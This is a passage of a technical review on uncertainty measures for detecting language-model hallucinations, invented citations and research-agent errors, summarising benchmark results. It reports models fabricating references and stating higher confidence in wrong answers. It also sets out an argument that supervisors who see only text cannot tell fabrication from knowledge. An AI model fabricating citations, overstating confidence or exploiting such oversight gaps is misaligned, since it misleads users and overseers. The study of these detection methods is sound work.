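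## Forty-six uncertainty measures tested against labelled hallucinations

A model that writes no hedges may still have divided its probability among several different continuations. Researchers have developed dozens of uncertainty scores based on this spread. Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 of them on the same answers and measured how well each separated answers with hallucinations from those without. Of their four tasks, the closest to citation checking was judging whether an answer is faithful to a supplied text, and the scores were weakest on that task on average.

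### One short answer, scored several ways

Suppose someone asks a model what happened to Marrowby's water leaks, and the model answers "Leaks fell". To keep the arithmetic short, let each word be one token, with these made-up probabilities:

| Position | Chosen word | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Leaks" 0.9 | "Losses" 0.1 |
| Second | "fell" 0.5 | "dropped" 0.4, "rose" 0.1 |

**Sequence probability** multiplies the probabilities of the chosen words, here 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The score is the negative logarithm of that product, 0.80 nats, so a higher score means more uncertainty. Each extra token raises the score or leaves it unchanged, so long answers tend to look riskier than short ones. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect and gives 0.40, the logarithm of a measure called perplexity.

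**Mean token entropy** also uses the probabilities of the words the model didn't choose. The two positions have entropies of 0.33 and 0.94, so their mean is 0.63.

Neither calculation takes account of what the words mean. Most of the uncertainty at the second position is between "fell" and "dropped", which say the same thing. **Claim-conditioned probability** is an attempt to leave that kind of uncertainty out. An entailment model sorts the alternatives at each position into those that keep the meaning of the chosen word, those that contradict it, and the rest, which drop out of the calculation. The value for the position is then

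(probability of words that keep the meaning) / (probability of words that keep it or contradict it)

"Losses" keeps the meaning of "Leaks", so the first position gets 1. The second gets (0.5 + 0.4)/(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1), or 0.9, and the product over the whole answer is 0.9.

Swapping two of the probabilities, so that "rose" has 0.4 and "dropped" has 0.1, makes the model much more uncertain about whether the leaks fell. The sequence probability stays at 0.45 and the mean entropy at 0.63. Only the claim-conditioned probability changes, from 0.9 to 0.6.

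The version that Agnimo and colleagues tested considers the ten most probable tokens at each position. It gives the entailment model these tokens without the surrounding sentence. That is enough to compare the meanings of "fell" and "rose", but probably not those of fragments of a name or a year.

### Semantic entropy

Another way to separate meaning from wording is to have the model answer the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if an entailment model judges that each follows from the other. The probability of a group C is the total probability of its answers, divided by the total for all the sampled answers. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the M groups:

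SE = −[P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + … + P(C_M) ln P(C_M)]

Agnimo and colleagues credit the measure to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced it in 2023, and to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues.

Suppose five samples come back from the Marrowby question, each worded differently. With the original probabilities they are:

| Sample | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaks fell" | 0.45 | Down |
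| "Leaks dropped" | 0.36 | Down |
| "Losses fell" | 0.05 | Down |
| "Losses dropped" | 0.04 | Down |
| "Leaks rose" | 0.09 | Up |

The "down" group has 0.90 of the total probability of 0.99, or 91%, and the "up" group has the other 9%. The semantic entropy is 0.09 + 0.22, or about 0.30 nats. Treating the five wordings as five different answers gives 1.22 nats, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. Swapping the probabilities of "rose" and "dropped", as before, raises the semantic entropy to 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups.

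Semantic entropy takes extra computation because the model has to write every extra answer in full and an entailment model has to compare the answers in pairs. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, all the answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

### The rest of the 46

The measures fall into six families, which differ mainly in what a developer needs access to.

| Family | Measures | What it needs | Example |
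|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 10 | Probabilities for one answer | Mean token entropy |
| Samples with probabilities | 9 | Several answers and their probabilities | Semantic entropy |
| Internal state | 4 | Attention weights or hidden states | AttentionScore, based on how strongly each token attends to itself |
| Trained reference | 5 | Hidden states and a set of training answers | Distance from a typical answer |
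| Self-assessment | 2 | Probability of the word "True" | Asking the model whether its answer is true |
| Text only | 16 | Several answers, no probabilities | Number of different meanings among them |

Agnimo and colleagues drew ten samples per question for most of the measures that require sampling. They applied the measures to three open models, Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

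### Four tasks with four kinds of error

The supplied-text task uses RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers to questions about a passage, and descriptions of structured data. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicts with the source or has no basis in it, even if the text is true. Citation validators apply a similar standard. Agnimo and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any marked text, which made 57% to 67% of the answers wrong, depending on the model.

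The annotators labelled answers that the models wrote when the dataset was built, but the dataset doesn't include token probabilities. Agnimo and colleagues recovered them by running each model over its own original answers and recording the probability it gave to each successive token. They didn't generate new answers, which would have been easier, because the human labels wouldn't have applied to them.

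In the other three tasks, the models get no source. PreciseWikiQA contains short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, LongWiki requires longer answers, and NonExistentRefusal contains questions about things that don't exist, which the models should decline to answer. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers for all three tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B relabelled them, the ranking of the measures hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99).

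These AUROCs are averages over the three models:

| Measure | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
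| Answer length in tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The last two rows are for comparison and aren't among the 46 measures. AlignScore is a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another, so it needs a reference text as well as the answer.

The LongWiki column is hard to interpret because its labels depend on the number of supported claims as well as on accuracy. The score combines the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, up to a quota of 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error because it falls below 0.5. An uncertainty measure that correctly rated this answer as safe would score lower as a result.

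### When the answer should follow a supplied text

About three quarters of the 46 measures averaged below 0.5 on RAGTruth, so they tended to rate faithful answers as riskier than unfaithful ones. Even the better measures were unstable across individual models.

| Model | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
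| Llama 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Mean token entropy was barely better than guessing for all three. One likely reason is that averaging hides a few uncertain tokens in a long answer. The answers average 194 tokens, and in more than half of those with a hallucination, the marked text makes up less than 10% of the tokens.

Semantic entropy has a different problem here. It is calculated from fresh samples, without using the answer that the annotators labelled, so it describes the question rather than that answer. The formula also works poorly on long texts. Two samples of 200 tokens can easily differ by 5 nats in log-probability, which makes one about 150 times as probable as the other. If they fall into separate groups, the more probable one gets over 99% of the weight and the entropy is about 0.04, however much the two disagree.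 Long answers seldom entail each other in both directions, so separate groups are probably common. These problems don't explain why Mistral's score fell as low as 0.32. Reversing the measure would give 0.68 for Mistral but only 0.52 for the larger Llama.

AlignScore averaged 0.71, which isn't high either. Goo and colleagues' three scored verifiers reached 0.87 to 0.90 on SciFact, though on much shorter texts. AlignScore's advantage on RAGTruth was that its AUROC varied little from one model to another, while sequence probability's ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. For Mistral, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability (both 0.76) beat AlignScore (0.70) without any reference text, so the uncertainty signal can be strong. But a developer couldn't have known in advance that it would be strong for Mistral and almost absent for Llama 2 7B.

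A second metric, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much answer quality improves when a developer discards the most uncertain answers first. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is as good as discarding the worst answers first. On RAGTruth, the average was 0.17 for mean token entropy, −0.05 for semantic entropy, 0.33 for sequence probability and 0.51 for AlignScore.

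The annotators also recorded whether each error contradicts the source or adds something that the source doesn't mention. Additions were harder to detect. For Llama 2 7B, the best of 45 measures reached 0.58 on additions and 0.68 on contradictions. For the 13B model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.75. Each figure is for the measure that did best in that case, chosen after the results were known, so a developer who had to choose a measure beforehand would probably do worse. Additions matter a great deal in cited reports, where a common failure is to cite a real source that doesn't contain the claim.

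### Answer length

The number of tokens in the answer was the best predictor of hallucination for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

Part of this arises because a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. If every sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, an answer of three sentences has a 14% chance of at least one, and an answer of fifteen sentences has a 54% chance. When Agnimo and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC for length averaged 0.54 to 0.57, depending on the model. A validator that judges one claim at a time would gain little from knowing the report's length.

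Any measure that grows with answer length scores higher partly because hallucinated answers tend to be longer. Perplexity differs from sequence probability only in dividing by the number of tokens, and for Llama 2 13B that division lowers the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.35. Among answers of similar length, sequence probability performed at or below chance for both Llama models. For Mistral, its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five length groups, so for that model the measure detects something besides length.

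AttentionScore, the best of the 46 on RAGTruth, also adds up a contribution from every token, including those in the prompt. Its scores correlate with answer length (0.61). But for Llama 2 13B, it reached 0.77 in some length groups and only 0.50 in others, so length can't explain all of its success.

Length might also explain the study's oddest result. The measures that compare an answer's hidden states with those of typical answers were among the worst overall, and on RAGTruth one of them, Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.27. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer needn't look unusual, because the model produces it the same way as any other. That would account for a result near 0.5, but 0.27 means that hallucinated answers looked more typical than faithful ones. The measure averages hidden states over all of an answer's tokens, and averages over more tokens vary less. Long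 answers, which have more hallucinations, would therefore tend to look more typical. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The length check was possible only on RAGTruth. On LongWiki, for example, 99% of Llama 2 13B's answers reached the 256-token limit, so their lengths barely varied.

### Choosing a measure from someone else's benchmark

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether a developer can choose an uncertainty measure by taking the one that did best in a published test. They ranked the measures on each task and compared the rankings between tasks using Kendall's tau. For two tasks, tau is the share of pairs of measures that keep the same order on both, minus the share that switch.

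With the model held fixed, the average tau between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, so about 55% of pairs of measures kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. A good result on trivia questions is therefore almost no help in choosing a measure for summaries.

Rankings carried over better between models on the same task. Tau was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. So even if the developer of a citation checker tests on the right kind of task, the results may not hold for a different model.

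On NonExistentRefusal, mean token entropy performed very differently across models, with an AUROC of 0.56 for Mistral and 0.26 for Llama 2 13B. The Llama model tended to have lower entropy when it went along with a false premise than when it declined, so a threshold set on Mistral and applied to Llama would have flagged mostly correct refusals.

The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top. Mahalanobis distance and a close variant were among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Claim-conditioned probability was one of the best compromises between a high average and a steady rank. Sequence probability is reasonable to try first because it takes almost no extra computation.

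### Short factual questions

The measures did much better on PreciseWikiQA. Sequence probability reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 2 7B, and semantic entropy reached 0.74 and 0.71. The best measures averaged 0.75 over the three models. These methods suit short answers because most of the tokens bear on the relevant fact, and it is clear whether two samples agree.

Those models got only 7% to 14% of the questions right, so the test mainly showed whether a measure could pick out a few correct answers from many wrong ones. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tested seven newer, more accurate models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy computed from 32 samples had an average AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.66 on MMLU, a set of exam questions that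 often require reasoning.

Grouping 32 sampled answers by meaning can take an entailment model about a thousand comparisons for a single question. Phillips and colleagues therefore trained a small student network to predict how varied the answers would be before the language model writes any of them. They trained it on embeddings of 32 sampled answers to each of 4,000 questions. The student takes the language model's hidden state at the end of the question and predicts a probability distribution over answer embeddings. The entropy of that distribution is the risk score.

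| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Work for each new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.66 | 32 samples and up to 1,024 comparisons |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 0.70 | 0.65 | 32 samples |
| Student network | 0.71 | 0.62 | One pass over the question |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.77 | 0.68 | One pass over the question |

The student did about as well as the sampled embeddings it learned from, with a small fraction of the computation. On TriviaQA it beat them for four of the seven models. Phillips and colleagues think this is partly because the spread of the samples is zero whenever a model repeats the same wrong answer, whereas the student can still give that question a higher risk than others. But the simple probe was better on both datasets, and the only extra thing it needs is a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

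The student can also score a finished answer by how probable its embedding is for the question. On TriviaQA, this score separated real answers from answers to other questions with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, but correct answers from incorrect ones with AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.62. Goo and colleagues' verifier also did much worse on errors that stay on topic.

### The shape of the entropy distribution

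Averaging a sequence of token entropies discards most of its information. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tried to keep more of it. They ran ten models, including Llama 3 8B and four from OpenAI, on eight sets of questions, with up to 500 answers for each model on each set. A language model marked the answers right or wrong.

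They first pooled the token entropies from correct and wrong answers separately in each combination, then compared the two distributions. The difference was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 combinations. After they shifted the distributions to have the same mean, it was significant in all 80, so the distributions also differ in shape. But the differences are small. In the median combination, the share of tokens above any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points between correct and wrong answers. With thousands of tokens in each pool, a difference can be significant even if it is too small to be much use on a single answer.

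Their detector, the calibrated entropy score, combines an answer's mean entropy with its highest single entropy:

CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set whose entropy is x or less. Suppose two answers both have a mean entropy at the 80th percentile of the reference tokens, but the most uncertain token is at the 99th percentile in the first answer and the 90th in the second. The first answer scores √(0.80 × 0.99), or 0.89, and the second scores √(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.85. They would have scored the same on mean entropy alone.

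This partly solves the problem of averaging hiding a single uncertain token, but only for short texts. If tokens are independent draws from the reference set, the highest entropy among 10 tokens falls on average at about the 91st percentile, and the highest among 1,000 at the 99.9th. Nearly every long report would therefore have an F(maximum) close to 1, whether or not it contained an error.

The new score did only slightly better than simpler scores on the tests. Averaged over the eight datasets, its AUROC was 0.665 for Llama 3 8B and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for length-normalised entropy, an older average over the answer's tokens. Villani and colleagues compared 44 ways of summarizing the entropies and found that theirs had the best average rank, so some of the small lead may come from choosing the formula on the same data. They also built the reference set from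 the answers they were scoring, but this probably matters less, because a version that uses no right-or-wrong labels did just as well.

The paper also proves that the score's false alarms become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, assuming that the entropies are independent. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of d tokens, the bound on the false alarm rate is exp(−2mg²/(ln d)²), where g is the gap between the average entropy of correct answers and the mean entropy that triggers the alarm. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a gap of half a nat, the bound is 69%. The actual rate may be far lower, but the bound is too loose to be much use to a developer at that length.

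Semantic entropy did noticeably worse in this study than in Phillips and colleagues'. On TriviaQA it had an AUROC of 0.70 for Llama 3 8B and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Villani and colleagues drew 10 samples per question instead of 32 and used different prompts, a different judge and different models, any of which could have lowered the result. A single published AUROC for semantic entropy is therefore a rough guide, even for the dataset it was measured on.

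### What carries over to cited reports

In the main study, Agnimo and colleagues tested three small models released in 2023. They had little choice, because RAGTruth's human labels apply to particular answers by particular models, and these three were the small open ones. Testing a current model in the same way would require people to label a new set of answers. The two other papers used some newer models, but Phillips and colleagues tested none larger than 8 billion parameters, and the OpenAI models that Villani and colleagues tested are no longer current. Better models make fewer errors, but it isn't clear whether their remaining errors come with more uncertainty or less.

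The favourable results also come from short answers. Three of Villani and colleagues' datasets (SQuAD, CoQA and DROP) contain questions about a given passage, and on these the calibrated entropy score reached 0.62 to 0.74 for the two models above. The measures may therefore fail on RAGTruth mainly because its answers are longer and each has one label for the whole text, rather than because the prompt includes a source. If so, scoring each claim separately might work better. RAGTruth marks the exact words that are wrong, and Agnimo and colleagues suggest using those marks to test whether uncertainty rises at the error. Entropy needs separate tests on the text of generated references and across the many steps of an agent's work.

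A developer who wants to use any of these measures must first label some of the system's own output, because results from other tasks and models transfer poorly. The same labels could calibrate a verifier, so the uncertainty score is worth adding only if it catches errors the verifier misses, which can't be determined from its AUROC alone.

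## Token entropy and invented citations: a signal that reverses

Some of the uncertainty scores that Agnimo and colleagues tested were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports two more reversals. Models that were asked how confident they were tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers. Token entropy generally worked in the expected direction, except on citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. A validator that sent the highest-entropy references to a reviewer would therefore pick out the real ones first.

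### Questions with and without answers

The paper describes five types of question, and its main test adds a sixth, about invented citations.

| Type | Example | Questions in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Common fact | The capital of France | 80 |
| True but implausible | Wombats' cube-shaped droppings | 20 |
| Plausible invention | A syndrome with a made-up name | 25 |
| Obvious invention | A treaty that never existed | 25 |
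| Private or future | Whether it will rain next Thursday | 25 |
| Invented citation | A reference to a work that doesn't exist | 25 |

The first two types are "knowable" and the other four are "unknowable", meaning the right response to those four is to decline. Four small open models (OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B) answered all 200 questions, giving 800 responses. Code graded the answers on simple facts, and Qwen3 4B, one of the models tested, graded the rest. Mason reviewed 80 random responses without seeing the grades and agreed with 75 of them.

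### Stated confidence

Mason and Anand measured stated confidence by asking each model how confident it was in its answer. The AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across models.

A score this far below 0.5 is still informative, because a developer could treat high confidence as the warning sign instead, which would give an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72. That is at least as good as the paper's other text-based signals, since answer length reached 0.63 and combinations of text features never exceeded 0.70.

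The reversal appeared in all four model families, which is some evidence that it is dependable. But stated confidence was highest on plausible inventions, moderate on knowable questions and lower on private or future questions. The reversed score would catch the plausible inventions, but it would rate a made-up forecast for next Thursday as safer than an answer naming the capital of France. The signal's direction therefore depends on the mix of questions. Mason and Anand don't give the number of answers behind these AUROCs.

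Other models show the opposite pattern. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, claims that Qwen and Llama introduced with phrases such as "I am confident" were right more often than their other claims. A developer would therefore have to check whether such phrases accompany more accurate or less accurate claims for each model and kind of question.

### What the entropy score separates

Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 over the 800 responses. This figure measures how well entropy separates knowable questions from unknowable ones, not right answers from wrong ones. Before any checking, 75.8% of the responses were right, so about 194 were wrong. Even if every error came from the 400 responses to unknowable questions, more than half of those 400 were correct, presumably because the model declined to answer. High entropy on these correct responses still raises the AUROC.

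AUROCs for the same distinction ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 on five other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B. For these models, Mason and Anand had only the five most probable tokens at each step. The highest token entropy in a response worked better than the mean for the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

The paper is inconsistent about whether high or low token entropy is a warning sign. It describes fabrication as often having low entropy, but its checking method works only if high entropy indicates fabrication. Part of the confusion comes from the word "confidence", which can mean either the certainty expressed in a model's text or how concentrated its token probabilities were. A model can spread probability over several names and still output one with wording that expresses certainty.

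The two descriptions of entropy can also both be true. An AUROC of 0.757 means that responses to unknowable questions had higher entropy in about three quarters of the pairs, so many fluent inventions could still have low entropy. However, two of the paper's chart captions are inconsistent. One gives a known fact a mean entropy of about 0.13 and describes fabrications as much higher, while the other describes fabricated responses as having lower entropy. The first fits the rest of the paper better, since otherwise the result on citations would not be a reversal.

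### Invented references with low entropy

According to Mason and Anand, the signal reverses because a model can invent a reference by following a familiar format, with a common surname, "et al." and a recent year, but has to recall particular details to give a real one. It may be less certain of those details, which would raise token entropy.

The evidence for this is thin. The four models gave 100 responses to 25 citation prompts, all about invented references. The main test has no matching set of real references, and the paper gives neither an average entropy nor an AUROC for the comparison. Some of the low entropy might also come from models declining to answer. Mason and Anand note that models trained to decline unanswerable questions do so with low entropy, so a model that often replied that it knew of no such paper would lower the average for these prompts.

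Studies of repeated prompts suggest that models are usually less certain about invented references than about real ones. If a model were nearly certain of every token in an invented reference, it would tend to produce the same one each time. *GhostCite* (2026) measured how stable citations were across repeated runs. Average stability was as much as 0.58 for valid citations and at most 0.23 for invented ones. Naser found a similar pattern across models. Only 16.5% of the titles cited by a single model matched a real record, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more.

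A reference can vary from run to run and still have low mean entropy. Suppose an invented reference has 30 tokens, of which 28 are certain. The other two are a surname and a year, each with four equally likely options. These two tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats each, so the mean over all 30 is 0.09, lower than the paper's figure for a known fact. Two runs would give the same reference only one time in 16.

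This accounts for low entropy in invented references but not for higher entropy in real ones. A model that has memorized a reference should have near-zero entropy at every token. The citations that recurred most often in *GhostCite* were to famous papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net. The reversal might therefore hold for obscure works, whose details a model has only partly memorized, and disappear for famous ones. Testing this would require real and invented references in the same format, with the real ones sorted by citation count.

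The closest parallel is Agnimo and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 13B had lower entropy when it accepted a false premise. The finding didn't hold for Mistral 7B, and it doesn't concern references.

The explanation also may not apply to research agents. An agent that has retrieved a page can copy the link from its context instead of recalling it, which should give very low entropy. The entropy would be just as low if the page was real but didn't support the sentence citing it.

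### What a checking budget buys

Mason and Anand recommend using entropy to choose which general answers to check, and looking up citations in a database. To compare strategies, they suppose a developer can check only 10%, 20% or 30% of responses. Each strategy ranks the responses by risk, the checker examines the riskiest, and the system withdraws any fabrication the checker finds. They use the term "cost surface" for how accuracy varies with the strategy and the share of responses checked.

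The random and perfect columns below are calculated from the starting accuracy of 75.8%, assuming that checking an error always corrects it. A perfect ranking puts every wrong response ahead of every right one.

| Responses checked | Random choice | Longest first | By entropy | Entropy plus lookup | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 95.8% |
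| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 100% |

With a 30% budget, using entropy to choose which responses to check raises accuracy by 14.4 points. Just under half of the 240 checks find an error, which removes about 60% of all the errors, twice as many as checking at random. Ranking by length does nearly as well, even though Mason and Anand balanced the responses so that right and wrong ones had similar lengths within each type of question, which made length little help in finding errors within a type.

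Adding the lookup raises accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%, or about 13 more correct responses out of 800, but at the 10% budget it lowers accuracy slightly. Citation prompts account for 12.5% of the responses, so a 10% budget can't cover them all, and lookups may displace more useful checks. The paper gives no margin of error for either difference.

The small gain probably understates the value of lookups. A database search counts as one check in the budget, the same as an expert's review of an answer, but takes far less effort. A developer could look up every reference automatically and use the whole budget for everything else. But the test can't measure how many genuine references a lookup would wrongly reject, because every citation prompt involved an invented one.

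The percentages also depend on the test's unusual mix of questions, half of which have no answer. An agent with fewer errors would gain fewer points from the same amount of checking. Mason and Anand advise developers to set new thresholds on their own data.

### The argument that text is not enough

The paper also argues that a supervisor who sees only text can't reliably tell knowledge from plausible invention. Suppose someone asks a model what Dunmore's 2021 study concluded. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines if it doesn't. A model without search gets the same question in both cases, so it is equally likely to decline in either case. If honesty means responding correctly at least 90% of the time, the model would have to report the conclusion at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible. The same is true for any standard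 above 50%.

This proof keeps the model fixed while the world changes. But if Dunmore's study exists, the model's training data may mention it, and the model only has to be honest in the world that produced that data. The proof is strongest for works so obscure that the data contains no trace of them.

A model with search may retrieve different documents depending on whether a study exists, so Mason and Anand add a second argument, about training. In it, a supervisor rewards responses but has limited resources for checking each one. If a check would take more than that, the supervisor sees the same question and response whether or not the study exists, and gives the same reward. Training then can't teach the model to give that response when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

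Adding judges doesn't help if each one receives only what the previous judge passed on, because a later judge can't recover information that an earlier one never had. Mason and Anand say this limit doesn't apply to judges that go back to the original output or receive records of what the system retrieved.

The main steps were verified with the proof-checking language Lean, so the open question is whether the assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that checking takes more resources than are available, and accepting it means accepting most of the conclusion. This limit also applies to each response separately. A supervisor who could thoroughly check one response in fifty would reward real and invented studies differently on average, and the model could learn from that difference.

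The result shows that a supervisor seeing only the text can miss some fabrications, but the text often contains clues. Ranking responses by length alone raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6% at the largest budget. In *GhostCite*, the share of citations that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, so a recent date is a useful warning sign.

The argument doesn't apply when the supervisor can readily open the cited source. For most references, this takes a search and a few minutes of reading, or one call to a verifier. Mason and Anand give an obscure or non-existent citation as an example of something that takes too much effort to check, yet their remedy is to look citations up. The assumption that checking takes too much effort is more realistic for a book that only one library holds, or for a claim with no citation to open. It can also hold for checking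 whether a well-cited claim is true, since reading Dunmore's paper doesn't reveal whether the town's meters worked.

Mason and Anand add that the work of checking claims grows faster than the number of claims, because the claims also have to be consistent with one another. Comparing ten claims with each other takes up to 45 comparisons, and comparing 100 takes up to 4,950. A citation validator avoids this growth by comparing each claim only with its own sources.

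The first argument also applies to token entropy. The same model given the same question produces the same token probabilities, and therefore the same entropy, whether or not Dunmore's study exists. Entropy can help in practice because training data tends to contain more about real things than about invented ones, but only outside evidence can establish whether a particular study exists.

### Which models return token probabilities

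Computing entropy adds only about 2.4% to the work of generating a response, according to Mason and Anand, but several leading developers don't give users the token probabilities it requires. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol. A research agent that relies on reasoning therefore can't use token entropy with any of these models.

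Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later asked on Google's forum whether their absence from newer models was a bug, and was told that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. For every Claude model, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves the field empty. xAI's *Chat Completions* describes the same behavior for grok-4.20 and newer models. Neither interface returns an error, so a validator that treats a missing value as zero entropy would rate every sentence as safe.

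It is less clear whether DeepSeek's V4 models return log-probabilities while reasoning. Log-probabilities aren't among the four settings that DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* guide lists as unsupported in that mode, but the guide doesn't confirm that the models return them.

Open-weight models remain the dependable option for computing entropy. A developer could also pass a closed model's report through an open model and compute entropy there, but that would measure how predictable the text is to the open model, which may be quite different from how certain the closed model was. Asking the closed model for the same reference several times requires no probabilities, and the results from Naser and *GhostCite* suggest that it would help the developer decide which references to look up first.

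## Token entropy across an agent's reasoning and actions

The uncertainty scores in the last two sections mostly describe a single answer to a single question. A research agent also plans, issues search queries, copies links and takes notes before it writes its report, and token entropy differs greatly between these kinds of text. It is close to zero while the agent copies a link and much higher when the agent begins a plan. The mean entropy of a run therefore depends heavily on how much of each kind of text the run contains, and copying a long passage lowers the mean without making the agent more reliable.

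Mean token entropy can also be low when an agent keeps repeating an error. If it misreads a page at the third step, the misreading stays in the context for every later step, and repeating it may be the most predictable output.

### One number for a whole run

Accurate estimates for each step wouldn't necessarily give an accurate estimate for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and reports 90% confidence each time. If the mistakes are independent, all ten steps are right in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of runs. If the only possible mistake is a misunderstanding that makes all ten steps wrong, the figure is 90%. The confidence for each step is accurate in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and they found that errors at different steps of real runs were correlated.

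*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on research agents. In the study, five open models of 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters searched the web to answer questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A judge model compared each final answer with the correct one. The table gives AUROCs for predicting a wrong answer, averaged here over the three sets of questions.

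| Model | Mean entropy, all steps | Entropy, last step | Stated confidence, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Mean entropy was moderately useful for identifying wrong runs in three models and useless for Kimi. The pattern was reversed for DeepSeek, whose wrong runs tended to have lower entropy than its right ones. For all five models, entropy in the last step alone identified wrong runs better than entropy across the whole run.

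Stated confidence did even better and requires no token probabilities. In Mason and Anand's results, by contrast, models stated higher confidence in wrong answers. The difference may be because an agent that has searched can report whether it found anything, while a model answering from memory has less evidence to judge by. The agents were still far too confident. In runs of at least 11 steps, their final confidence averaged 65%, but only 31% of the answers were right. Their confidence is therefore useful for ranking runs, but not as a probability.

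None of the signals was much use halfway through a run, when their average AUROCs were all 0.60 or lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, which they detected in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. An agent's doubts about a search it later abandons are a poor guide to its final answer. On BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC of GLM-4.7's stated confidence rose from 0.54 just before the model's last change of direction to 0.82 five steps after it.

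### Opposite signals in reasoning and action

Measuring entropy separately for each kind of text may recover some information that an average loses. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) divided each step of a coding agent's work into reasoning, where the agent decides what to do, and action, where it writes a command or other tool call. They measured token entropy across 500 runs, half of them successful. Entropy was high during reasoning and fell sharply at the start of the action, where command syntax leaves fewer choices.

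Failing steps had higher token entropy than successful ones in their reasoning, but lower entropy in their actions. The lower entropy may partly come from stuck agents repeating commands they have already tried, which are easy to predict because they are in the context.

Suppose an agent writes two scripts to calculate Marrowby's leak rate, with these made-up entropies in nats:

| Script | Reasoning (100 tokens) | Action (100 tokens) | Mean of all 200 |
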